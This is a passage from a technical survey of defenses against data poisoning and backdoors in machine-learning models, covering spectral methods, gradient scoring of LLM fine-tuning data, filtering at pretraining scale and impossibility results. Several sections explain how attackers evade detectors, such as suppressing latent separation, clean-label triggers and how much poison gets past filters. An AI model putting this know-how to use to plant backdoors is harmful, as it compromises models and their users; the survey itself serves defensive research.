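Then there is a cut-off along $v$ such that less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples lie above it and less than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned examples lie below it. This is because the gap between the averages adds $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\Delta^2$ to the variance in its own direction, and if this is large compared with $\sigma^2$, $v$ must point roughly along the gap. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many examples can lie far from their average, then guarantees that the cut-off exists.

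The condition gets harder to meet as the poison gets rarer, at the same rate as in the calculation for k-means. It requires a gap of about $11\sigma$ when 5% of a class is poison, $24\sigma$ at 1% and $77\sigma$ at 0.1%. These gaps are sufficient but not necessary, and Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest constant. Even when the condition holds, the guarantee allows up to 237 false alarms in a class of 5,000 images with 250 poisoned.

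On CIFAR-10 the method did better than that. With 500 poisoned images in the target class, one round of removal left at most seven in the main experiments. With 250, the result depended on how well the network had learned the backdoor. No poisoned images were left when the attack success rate before removal was above 97%, but 24 were left when it was 83.3%, and 57 when it was 74.2%. Even with 57 left, the attack succeeded only 2.0% of the time after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images.

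A defender who doesn't know which class the attacker targeted has to remove examples from all of them. If the attacker can poison at most 250 images and the defender removes 375 from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, the defender loses 3,750 images, or 7.5% of the training set, of which at most 250 are poisoned.

Researchers have since applied spectral signatures to other kinds of data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies their use on models of program code, where backdoors succeeded every time even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

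### Correcting for ordinary variation

Spectral signatures fail when clean examples vary more than the poison does. If the two unusual birds in the invented class move slightly outwards, to (9, −1) and (−1, 9), the average stays at (5, 5), but the direction of greatest variation now runs through the birds. Each bird then scores 50, and each poisoned image scores only 2.

Poisoned examples can be detected even in a varied class of real images. When Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single "pets" class to increase the variation, their method still removed all the car pictures falsely labelled "pets". But the poison made up at least 5% of that class, and a smaller share would add less variation, which could make it harder to detect.

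Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, dealt with this by measuring the ordinary variation first and dividing it out. For each class, their program:

1. estimates the average and the covariance (how much the representations vary in each direction) of the clean examples alone;
2. rescales the representations so that clean examples vary equally in every direction, which statisticians call whitening;
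3. looks for directions in which the rescaled examples still vary too much;
4. scores each example by how far out it lies in those directions, and removes the highest scores.

The first step is the difficult one because the defender doesn't know which examples are clean. An ordinary estimate from the whole class would include the poisoned examples, and whitening would then shrink the direction that reveals them. SPECTRE therefore uses robust statistics, which are designed so that a small share of bad data has little influence on the result.

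Suppose the estimate in the altered example is exactly right. The eight clean images have an average of (4, 4), a variance of 12.75 in the direction of the unusual birds and a variance of 0.75 along the diagonal. After whitening, the unusual birds are about 2.0 units from the clean average and the poisoned images are about 8.2, so the poison stands out again.

SPECTRE still assumes that poisoned examples are a minority, that there are enough clean examples to estimate their variation, and that the poison can be distinguished from them after whitening. Hayase and colleagues report that it completely removed the backdoor in every benchmark attack that had succeeded, including cases with too little poison for earlier methods to work. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later proved a narrower result, that a defence built on SPECTRE prevents backdoors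 in a simplified setting.

### Whether poison has to stand apart

All three detectors assume latent separability, meaning that poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate groups in the latent representation, while an untouched class forms only one. Khaddaj and colleagues, whose own detector instead looks for the strongest feature in the data, point out that any detector has to assume something about the data or the attack. A detector's reliability therefore depends on how often its assumption holds and how easily an attacker can break it.

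Researchers knew early on that some attacks leave little separation between poisoned and clean data. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that clustering separates the two poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. Saha and colleagues ran the spectral signatures defence on their hidden-trigger attack, whose poisoned images have correct labels and no visible trigger. They told the defence which class to examine, and it flagged 135 images from a set of 800 that included 100 poisoned ones. A random selection of 135 would have included about 17 poisoned images. For most pairs of classes, the defence found no poisoned images, and at best it found almost half of them.

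Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested the assumption directly in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. They first confirmed that models represent poisoned and clean examples separately across a varied set of existing attacks. They suggested that this happens because the trigger's signal has to be strong enough to outweigh everything else in the picture, and because the model learns the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to the features it uses for ordinary pictures, so it does not need to represent the two kinds of example alike.

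Neither reason makes separation inevitable. Qi and colleagues designed adaptive attacks that reduced it, and detectors that rely on separation, including the three above, then performed poorly. Earlier attacks of this kind required control of the training process, but these required control of only a small part of the data. Clean accuracy hardly changed. Suppressing the separation tended to weaken the backdoor, but the researchers compensated for this and still report high attack success rates. Backdoors therefore commonly leave this trace, but a defender who doesn't find it can't conclude that the data is clean.

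Attackers may not have to aim for a fainter trace to get one. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) tested activation clustering and SPECTRE on four clean-label attacks, each with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Three used the selection method of Nguyen and colleagues, which is meant to strengthen the attack rather than make its trace fainter. The table gives the attack success rate after the defender removed the flagged examples and retrained.

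| Attack | No defence | Activation clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 4.3% | 12.4% |
| Selected images, small patch | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.6% |
| Selected images, blended picture | 93.8% | 93.8% | 56.1% |
| Selected images, wave pattern | 93.7% | 93.8% | 76.1% |

Activation clustering and SPECTRE both worked against Narcissus, though clean accuracy fell by about five points. Against the other three attacks, activation clustering made almost no difference and SPECTRE helped with only two. The poisoned images' correct labels probably explain part of this weakness. The representation of a bird with a patch should differ less from those of other birds than the representation of a plane mislabeled as a bird would.

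### A theorem about success and visibility

Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, proved that a stronger backdoor leaves a stronger trace, with an important exception. If this always held, a defender could at least count on catching the dangerous backdoors.

The setting is kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts from similarity and that Granziol uses as an exact model of very wide neural networks. The prediction for an input $x$ is

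$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, k(x, x_i)$$

where $k$ measures the similarity of two inputs and training sets the weights $\alpha_i$. The attacker adds $m$ almost identical poisoned examples at a point $\zeta$, with the false label $y_t$, and later presents a triggered input $x_0$. With $n$ training examples and a setting $\lambda$ that discourages extreme weights, the poison shifts the prediction at $x_0$ by

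$$\Delta f = k(x_0, \zeta)\, y_t\, \frac{m}{n\lambda + k(\zeta, \zeta)\, m}$$

This shift is the attack's efficacy. It grows in proportion to $m$ at first and then levels off.

The trace in this theorem is a curvature: how sharply the model's error bends as somebody varies the triggered input. Granziol shows that its main term is

$$\Lambda = R\,(\Delta f)^2, \qquad R = \frac{\|\nabla_x k(x_0, \zeta)\|^2}{k(x_0, \zeta)^2}$$

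For a fixed $R$, doubling the efficacy therefore quadruples the trace. Tran and colleagues measured a different trace, but their results follow a similar pattern. More poison escaped detection when the network had learned the backdoor less well.

The exception concerns $R$, which equals $r^2/\ell^4$ under a common similarity measure, the Gaussian kernel. Here $r$ is the distance between the triggered input and the poisoned examples, and $\ell$ is the distance over which similarity fades. With $\ell = 1$, reducing $r$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the similarity from 0.61 to 0.995 and lowers $R$ from 1 to 0.01. The poison becomes more effective, while the trace for a given efficacy falls to a hundredth of its previous value. As $r$ approaches zero, $\Lambda$ vanishes and the attack keeps its full strength.

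Granziol argues that real networks come close to this regime because they cluster everything with the same label in their last layer. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the average representations of ordinary images from each of the other nine classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the target class's average. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8.

The paper calls such attacks "provably spectrally undetectable", but its theorem covers less than that. The theorem is about curvature with respect to the input, while spectral signatures and SPECTRE measure how latent representations vary across a class, so it doesn't show that these defenses must fail. It also assumes that the poisoned examples are nearly identical, have wrong labels and outweigh everything else at the triggered input. It therefore leaves out clean-label attacks, varied poison and the way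 a network of ordinary size learns its own features. The formula for $\Lambda$ also omits a second curvature term, which is zero only if the model's output at $x_0$ matches the label exactly.

As predicted, when Granziol raised the poison rate in experiments with deep networks, the backdoor started to work before the trigger became visible in the curvature. But a warp like WaNet's, which people find hard to see, left a clear grid pattern in the curvature at a poison rate of only 0.1%.

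The paper also tests a defence that makes the model less sensitive to small changes in its input. With 2% poison, strengthening this defence lowered the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6% and clean accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Training five times as long raised clean accuracy back to 79.1%, but it also raised the attack success rate to 70.7%.

### Scoring each example by its gradient

Activation clustering, spectral signatures and SPECTRE compare examples that have the same label. Text written by a chat model has no such labels, and the comparisons work badly when there is very little poison or more poison than clean data. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by scoring each fine-tuning example separately, before any fine-tuning.

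Their program gives the model one example and computes the gradient, the change to the weights that would most quickly reduce the error on it. It does this only for the last layer, which turns the model's inner representation into a choice of token. The gradient is a large table of numbers, and its singular values $\sigma_1, \ldots, \sigma_k$ describe how its strength is divided among independent directions. The program takes the 16 largest, converts them to shares and computes their entropy, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

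$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}, \qquad \bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy, meaning that their singular values are more even. With only four singular values, for example, 7, 1, 1 and 1 would give a normalized entropy of 0.68, while 4, 3, 2 and 1 would give 0.92. The program plots the scores, looks for a valley between two peaks and removes every example that scores above it. If there is no clear valley, it uses a fixed threshold of 0.7.

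The detection method found every poisoned example in tests on Llama-2-7B, a language model from Meta. The tests covered all 16 combinations of four question-answering datasets and four kinds of trigger, including a biblical style, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero. The method also found all the poison at every poison rate from 1% to 90%, and in a test with an adaptive attack.

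False alarms varied more across the datasets. On three of them, the F1 score was between 97.4 and 99.9 out of 100. On the fourth, WebQA, it was about 70 to 73. Since recall was perfect, this means only 54% to 58% of the flagged examples were poisoned. When the data contained no poison, GradSentry kept 97.2% of it on average, but only 89.4% of WebQA.

These results may not carry over to other backdoors. Every attack made the model add the same sentence, with a malicious link, to the end of its answer. The gradient of the last layer is a sum with one term for each token, so a longer answer can spread the gradient over more directions even if nobody has tampered with it. Zhao and colleagues explain the difference between poisoned and clean examples by saying that a poisoned example has to teach the trigger as well as the task. But the model has not yet learned any trigger when the program computes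 the score, so the unusual ending of the answer may account for much of the difference. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another would be a harder test. The adaptive attack did not test this, because it kept the malicious sentence.

### Starting from a few known examples

SAGE, the method Han and colleagues propose, requires the defender to have found some poison already. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the defender has 22 verified images: two clean ones from each class and two poisoned ones. A separate network, trained on a different collection of photographs, measures the similarity $s_{ij}$ between each unverified image $i$ and each verified image $j$. With $g_j = 1$ for verified poison and $g_j = 0$ for verified clean images, the estimated probability that image $i$ is poisoned is

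$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

Here $\tau$ controls how much weight the most similar images get. SAGE removes every image that scores at least 0.5. The similarity network never trains on the suspect data, so the attacker's examples can't influence it.

The best detection results are against attacks that target one particular picture without a trigger. SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every CIFAR-10 setting and held the attack's success rate to 5% or less. It removed 769 to 995 images, 35% to 51% of them clean. In the hardest of these settings, EPIC, another defense, which looks for isolated gradients, removed over 19,000 images, fewer than 60 of them poisoned.

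SAGE was weaker against backdoors. For the four attacks in the table above, the success rates after cleaning were 13.1%, 27.2%, 46.2% and 34.0%. The last three rates are much lower than those after activation clustering or SPECTRE, but an attacker could still use a backdoor that works a third of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only about half the poison in an attack without a trigger, but that was enough to lower the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

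Finding the first two poisoned images may be the hardest part of the method. Han and colleagues cite a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images with correct labels and slightly altered content. At that rate, with 1% of the data poisoned, annotators would have to check about 1,400 images to identify two. A slower forensic examination might do better. The method also assumes that the verified poison resembles the rest, so an attacker could weaken it by using more varied poison. Han and colleagues discuss such adaptive attacks but did not test any.

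### What an accurate filter achieves at scale

Most of these experiments use datasets in which at least one example in a hundred is poisoned. Pre-training data can contain far less. Suppose a filter catches 99% of the poison and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean data, which is better than most of the results above. If a share $\pi$ of the data is poisoned, the filter's precision is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.99\,\pi}{0.99\,\pi + 0.001\,(1 - \pi)}$$

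| | 500 poisoned in 50,000 | 250 poisoned in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Poison caught | 495 | 247.5 |
| Clean examples flagged | 49.5 | about 100,000 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 0.25% |
| Poison left | 5 | 2.5 |

The filter is equally accurate in both columns. In the smaller dataset, someone could check all the flagged examples in a few days, and most would be poison. In the larger one, they would have to read about 400 flagged documents to find each poisoned one.

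If the developer deletes whatever the filter flags, the results in the second column look much better. Losing 100,000 documents out of 100 million hardly matters, and the two or three poisoned documents left are far fewer than the 250 that Souly and colleagues needed. But the false-alarm rate has to stay low. At the rate GradSentry had on clean WebQA data, the developer would lose more than ten million documents.

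An attacker can respond to filtering by supplying more poison. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) calculate how much they would need in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on protecting AI systems from tampering. They consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens and assume that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, about 287,000 tokens in total, are enough for a backdoor. To get that much past a filter that catches 99% of poison, an attacker needs about 29 million poisoned tokens. If the filter catches 99.9%, the attacker needs 287 million, which is only 0.00029% of the training data. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters let through enough poison to compromise a model.

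The attacker's task is harder than the percentages suggest. The attacker needs 250 documents without a filter, 25,000 with the first filter and 250,000 with the second. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, an attacker would have to try about 19 million pages to get 25,000 documents included. So many similar documents would also give the defender more repetition to find. An attacker who controls a large website or a dataset that developers trust could supply this many documents more easily.

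The calculation also overstates the filter's protection because it assumes that each poisoned document independently has a 99% chance of being caught. Poisoned documents from one attacker usually resemble each other, so a filter is likely to catch nearly all of them or nearly none. A filter that catches 99% of the poison in a benchmark may catch none of a kind the benchmark doesn't include, and in that case 250 documents would still be enough to plant a backdoor.

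## Whether a backdoor can be told apart from an ordinary feature

Every detector so far relies on some difference between poisoned and clean examples, so it misses attacks that lack that difference. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that better engineering can't solve this problem because a trigger is just another feature of the data, like a hat or a patch of grass.

### Hats on cats and tennis balls

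Their argument has three steps:

1. A trigger is a feature, meaning a property that some pictures have and others lack.
2. Natural datasets already contain rare features that affect a model in the same way.
3. Without assumptions about natural data or about the attack, therefore, no test of the dataset can tell a planted trigger from a natural feature.

The opening premise is true by definition, because a feature is formally any function $\phi$ that gives 1 for pictures with a given property and 0 for the rest. "Has a yellow square" is therefore as much a feature as "has cat ears". But we can't learn much from such a broad definition about whether real triggers resemble real features. The main support for the argument comes from two cases.

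In one, Khaddaj and colleagues pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels alone. The trained model then leaned towards "cat" whenever a hat appeared on something else. A cat in a hat is an unusual picture but a possible one, and its label is right. (The pasted hats were only somewhat realistic, so a careful person might have noticed them. The researchers expect that better editing would fix this.)

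The other case involved no change to the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". On CIFAR-10, antlers similarly make a model more likely to classify a picture as "deer".

I think the tennis ball is the weaker example. A picture of a dog with a tennis ball contains a tennis ball, so the model's answer is at least half right, whereas a hat is no evidence of a cat. The example shows that a small addition can determine a model's answer without any poisoning, but not that natural data contains links as arbitrary as the ones attackers choose. However, models also learn from backgrounds and other accidental features, which are closer to the hat.

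### A limit on universal detectors

Khaddaj and colleagues argue from examples. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, proved a related theorem. Their detector has to decide whether a dataset of $N$ examples contains poison. It knows the exact probability distribution of clean examples, $P_0$, which no real defender does, but not the distribution of poisoned ones, $P_b$. It may be wrong with probability at most $\alpha$, whatever the two distributions are, as long as they differ enough:

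$$\mathrm{TV}(P_0, P_b) \ge 1 - \beta$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible examples and is large, the detector needs at least about

$$N \approx \sqrt{\beta\,|\mathcal{X}|\,\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, that is $10^{3697}$ pictures of the size used in CIFAR-10. For Iris, a tiny table of flower measurements, it is about 60 rows.

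An artificial case shows where the square root comes from. Suppose clean pictures were drawn uniformly from all possible pictures, and poisoned ones uniformly from a secret thousandth of them. Any poisoned picture could then also be a clean one, so the only clue would be that pictures from the smaller pool repeat sooner. The first repeat typically takes about as many draws as the square root of the pool's size, and with $256^{3072}$ possible pictures, nobody would ever see one.

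Real photographs are nothing like this, which limits the theorem's practical use. It shows that every detector fails on some combination of data and attack, but not that any particular attack on photographs is undetectable. Pichler and colleagues accept that detectors work in specific situations. The third step of the argument therefore holds for a detector that must work on all data and against all attacks, which is more than most defenders need.

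They also complain that almost all papers on defences test only backdoored models and don't report how often a method wrongly flags a clean model as backdoored. If natural features can look like triggers, this false positive rate is the figure a defender most needs.

### Who put the hat there

Two identical image datasets could both contain pictures of cats in hats, added by an attacker in one case and taken by a photographer who likes dressing up cats in the other. A detector that reads only the dataset must give the same answer for both because its input is the same.

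Provenance records offer a different kind of evidence that can separate the two cases. A log may show that one new account uploaded every hat, and the cryptographic fingerprints that Carlini and colleagues proposed show whether a file has changed since publication. But a fingerprint doesn't show whether the original contributor was honest. In the tennis ball case, there is no attacker for the records to identify.

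How much the distinction between a backdoor and an ordinary feature matters depends on what the defender wants. Someone who wants to ban an attacker has to know who added the hats and why. A developer who only wants a safe model has less reason to care, since anybody who discovers the link between hats and cats can exploit it, whether or not someone planted it. For that developer, a detector that flags a natural link hasn't made a mistake.

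Giving up the search for an attacker makes the problem easier, but the developer still can't delete every strong link that rests on a few examples, because some of those links are correct. A model should link tennis balls with the label "tennis ball", for example. The developer needs outside knowledge of the task to decide which features should count towards which label, and so which links to delete.

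### What each defence assumes

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by their assumptions. The last row of the table is their own proposal.

| Assumption | Defence that relies on it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples have separate latent representations | Activation clustering, spectral signatures | The attacker makes the representations overlap |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as being small | Programs that search for a small trigger | The trigger is large but looks natural, like a hat |
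| Training on poisoned examples doesn't help with clean ones | Incompatibility clustering | Poisoned examples with right labels do help |
| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Certified defences based on voting | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |
| The trigger is the strongest feature | The method of Khaddaj and colleagues | Another feature is stronger, or extra poison no longer changes the model |

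Some defences make the assumption openly. *Incompatibility Clustering as a Defense Against Backdoor Poisoning Attacks* (Jin, Sun and Rinard, 2021) defines two sets of examples as incompatible if training on one doesn't improve performance on the other. The defence trains a model on a random part of the data, keeps the examples the model handles best, and repeats this until it has a small group in which training on some members gives good predictions on the others. It sets that group aside and starts again on the rest. Finally, a model trained on each group votes on the other groups, with larger groups getting more weight, and the defender keeps the groups that win a majority.

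In tests on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, this reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. Jin and colleagues require that less than half the data be poisoned and that the trigger have no effect on a model trained only on the clean data, so the tennis ball doesn't count as a backdoor in their setting. These requirements are a reasonable way to make the problem solvable, but they don't address natural triggers.

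### Treating the trigger as the strongest feature

Telling a backdoor apart from an ordinary feature requires some assumption. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the backdoor affects the model at least as strongly as any other equally common feature, because a backdoor works only if the poisoned examples change the model a great deal.

To define strength, take a feature $\phi$ and let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on examples with that feature when exactly $k$ other training examples have it. The output here is a margin, roughly how strongly the model favours the label in the dataset over the alternatives. The strength at $k$ is the gain from one more example:

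$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

Suppose raising the number of patched pictures from 10 to 11 increases the average margin on patched pictures from −3.0 to −2.6. The patch then has a strength of 0.4 at $k = 10$. Grass might have a strength of 0.01, because the model recognises most pictures with grass by other means.

A defender can't compute this directly without knowing which pictures have the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues got around the problem by training 100,000 models, each on a random half of the dataset. For every picture $z$, they fitted a set of weights that predicts the output on $z$ from the list of pictures in the training subset $S'$:

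$$\mathbb{E}[f(z; S')] \approx \sum_{i \in S'} w_{z,i}$$

The weight $w_{z,i}$ estimates how much including picture $i$ raises the output on $z$. If $\Phi$ is the set of $p$ training pictures with the feature, its strength is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p} \sum_{z \in \Phi} \left( \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i \in \Phi} w_{z,i} - \frac{1}{n-p} \sum_{i \notin \Phi} w_{z,i} \right)$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset. In words, it is how much pictures with the feature help each other, minus how much all the other pictures help them. Two patched pictures falsely labelled "bird" teach the same rule, so each should raise the model's output on the other.

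The defender then looks for the group of pictures that help each other most. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that this group is exactly the set of poisoned pictures if the trigger is stronger than every other feature by a large enough margin and the fitted weights are accurate. Finding the best group takes too long, so their program starts with a random group and swaps pictures in and out while the total improves. It does this 1,000 times for each of several group sizes, and the defender removes the pictures that appear most often in the resulting groups.

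The method was tested on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy on pictures with the trigger, so low accuracy means the attack worked.

| Test | Reported poison rate | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Incompatibility clustering | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 19.90% | 19.68% | 30.99% | 86.15% | 85.06% |
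| 2. Wrong labels | 5% | 12.92% | 12.93% | 13.63% | 85.82% | 83.13% |
| 3. Wrong labels | 1.5% | 49.57% | 48.85% | 78.22% | 85.57% | 84.11% |
| 4. Wrong labels | 5% | 10.67% | 10.82% | 13.33% | 85.18% | 83.72% |
| 5. Right labels, altered pictures | 1.5% | 75.58% | 82.83% | 85.41% | 85.89% | 83.72% |
| 6. Right labels, altered pictures | 5% | 41.89% | 51.05% | 85.60% | 86.11% | 84.79% |
| 7. Right labels, trigger only | 5% | 71.68% | 73.28% | 82.70% | 82.31% | 84.02% |
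| 8. Right labels, trigger only | 10% | 52.08% | 56.78% | 71.93% | 71.27% | 84.66% |

The strongest-feature method worked in all eight tests. In the first, it raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 19.90% to 85.06%, close to the undefended model's 86.64% on clean pictures. In the same test, activation clustering made no difference and SPECTRE raised accuracy only to 20.17%, although Hayase and colleagues had reported strong results for SPECTRE.

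However, the older method of Jin and colleagues did slightly better in six of the tests. It fell behind only in the last two, where the poisoned pictures had correct labels and had not been altered to make them hard to recognise. The model still learns something about the class from such pictures, so a method that assumes it doesn't is naturally weaker against them.

The strongest-feature method is also wasteful. In most tests it removed 5,000 pictures, or 10% of the training set. Only 750 pictures were poisoned in the first test, so at least 85% of those removed were clean. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points across the eight tests. Each test also needed its own 100,000 models, which would take 69 days to train on one machine at a minute per model.

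### When the trigger is not the strongest feature

In the second test, the assumption failed at first. Khaddaj and colleagues knew which pictures were poisoned, so they could check whether their strength estimate separated those pictures from clean ones. The AUROC was 0.609, compared with at least 0.970 in the other seven tests.

The backdoor worked very well, but half of this dataset contains about 1,250 poisoned pictures, enough for the model to learn the trigger so thoroughly that one more made no difference. The backdoor's strength by this measure was therefore essentially zero. Training the models on 30% of the data instead, with about 750 poisoned pictures in each subset, raised the AUROC to 0.993.

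This exposes a gap in the argument for the assumption. If poisoning takes the model from ignoring the trigger to obeying it, the trigger's strength must be high at some number of poisoned examples, but not necessarily at the number the method measures. The researchers found the cause by plotting the strength of a trigger they already knew, which a defender can't do. A defender could try several subset sizes, but would have to retrain the models for each one.

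A natural feature might also be stronger than the trigger, in which case the method would remove the wrong pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that the natural feature would then be the more effective backdoor, so there is no reason to prefer a defence that finds the planted one. That is a good answer if the stronger feature is a link between hats and cats, but not if the feature is useful. Their own example of a strong feature is a rare breed of dog, where each extra picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Deleting those pictures would harm the model and leave the planted backdoor in place, which can be weaker than the natural feature and still work often enough for the attacker.

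The experiments can't show how common this problem is. All eight datasets contained a backdoor, and none of the triggers was a natural feature like the hat. A run on clean data would have shown which pictures the method deletes when there is no backdoor.

### Models with no room for a backdoor

Whether a backdoor is possible depends on what the model could learn besides its task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, studied this for two-class problems. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, gives the example of a spam filter that learns, from falsely labelled emails, to let through any spam with a small watermark.

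Manoj and Blum measure the room for such a rule by "memorization capacity". Let $h^*$ be the true classifier, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution of natural data and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. The capacity is the largest number $k$ of separate sets of inputs $X_1, \ldots, X_k$ such that, for every choice of labels $b_1, \ldots, b_k$, some classifier $\hat{h}$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

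$$\hat{h}(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\hat{h}(x) = h^*(x)\right] = 1$$

It must be able to label those sets in any way at all without a single mistake on natural data.

They proved that, if the sets must consist of inputs with a trigger, a backdoor exists exactly when the capacity is at least one. If the capacity is $k$, an attacker can plant $k$ backdoors at once. The handwritten digits in BadNets provide an example of spare capacity. One corner pixel is always dark in natural digits, so a simple linear classifier could give that pixel any weight without changing its output on any natural digit, and the poisoned examples determine that weight. More generally, if natural data fills only $s$ of $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least $d - s$.

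Backdoors are impossible in some other problems. Suppose the classifier must separate the classes with a straight line through a fixed point, and natural data occurs in every part of a rounded region around that point. Turning the line at all mislabels some natural data, so the capacity is zero. But a more flexible classifier can be backdoored even when natural data occurs everywhere. If the true rule along a line segment switches label once and the learner may use up to five switches, the capacity is at least two, because the four spare switches form two pairs and each pair can change the label at one tiny spot.

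Large neural networks can memorise randomly labelled data, so they probably have enough spare capacity to learn a backdoor. The theorem covers only false labels on inputs that natural data never contains, so it doesn't apply to a backdoor triggered by hats on cats, where the labels are correct and the trigger sometimes occurs naturally.

Manoj and Blum then asked whether a defender could skip detection and simply train a model that resists triggers. They judge a classifier $h$ by its robust loss, the share of examples that some allowed trigger would make it get wrong:

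$$L(h, S) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim S}\left[\max_{\text{trigger}} \mathbf{1}\{h(\text{trigger}(x)) \ne y\}\right]$$

If at most a third of the data is poisoned, a filter that removes enough poison and keeps nearly all the clean data makes it possible to learn a classifier with low robust loss. If at most a sixth is poisoned, a robust learner can also be used to filter the data, provided it tolerates twice the actual share of poison. The classifier it produces ignores triggers, so it disagrees with the false labels and shows which examples to delete. Filtering and robust training are therefore nearly equivalent, so robust training doesn't avoid the filtering problem.

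The result assumes that the defender knows every possible trigger, that no trigger changes an example's true label, and that there is enough clean data. It is about how much data the two tasks need, and it extends to computing time only where the defender can minimise the robust loss efficiently.

### Voting instead of detecting

A defender can also limit the damage from poison without knowing what it looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into $k$ parts, trains a separate classifier on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part using only the example's content, such as the sum of its pixel values. Adding or removing one example therefore changes one part and at most one vote.

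If 11 classifiers, each trained on a different part of the data, vote on a picture of a stop sign, an attacker who adds an example to one part can, at worst, change that classifier's vote from "stop" to "speed limit".

| Parts the attacker has changed | Stop | Speed limit | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 1 | Stop |
| 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 | Stop (ties go to the class listed first) |
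| 4 | 4 | 6 | 1 | Speed limit |

The answer is safe against any three additions or removals, however ordinary they look. If the winning class $c$ has $n_c$ votes, the guaranteed number is

$$\bar{\rho} = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\left(n_{c'} + \mathbf{1}\{c' < c\}\right)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the small correction deals with ties. Here it is $(8 - 2)/2 = 3$. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because the old version disappears from one part and the new one may land in another. The stop sign is therefore certified against only one altered picture.

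Levine and Feizi certified at least half the test images against more than 500 added images on handwritten digits, but only nine on CIFAR-10 and 20 on German traffic signs. The attacks in earlier sections are much larger than those last two limits. Narcissus needed only 25 altered CIFAR-10 images to succeed most of the time, but these count as 50 changes because each alteration is one removal and one addition.

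If the attacker can change only labels, the guarantees improve to cover more than 300 false labels on CIFAR-10, because each classifier can then safely learn from all the pictures and needs only the labels in its own part.

The weakness is that each classifier sees little data. Splitting the data into more parts gives more votes, but most parts may then have no examples of a rare breed of dog. To certify an answer against 250 added examples, it must win by about 500 votes. That requires at least 500 models, each trained on a five-hundredth of the data or less. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, this kind of voting is within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as each model learns as much as possible from its share of the data.

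The guarantee also ensures only that the poison hasn't changed the answer, not that the answer is right. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it protects against a backdoor only if the trigger wouldn't already work on a model trained without poison. Eleven classifiers trained without poison could all vote "tennis ball" for a picture of a dog, and the certificate would still be valid.

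### Attackers who control the model

Some papers prove that a backdoor is undetectable in a much stronger sense, but the attacker in these papers builds or edits the model, so the proofs don't settle the question for backdoors planted through training data.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a client. They give two guarantees:

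- **Black-box undetectability.** A client who can only query the original and the backdoored model can't feasibly find a single input on which they differ. This assumes secure digital signatures.
- **White-box undetectability.** Even with the full model and its training data, no efficient program can tell whether the model has a backdoor. They proved this for two simple kinds of network, assuming that certain problems about lattices or about hidden patterns in random data are hard.

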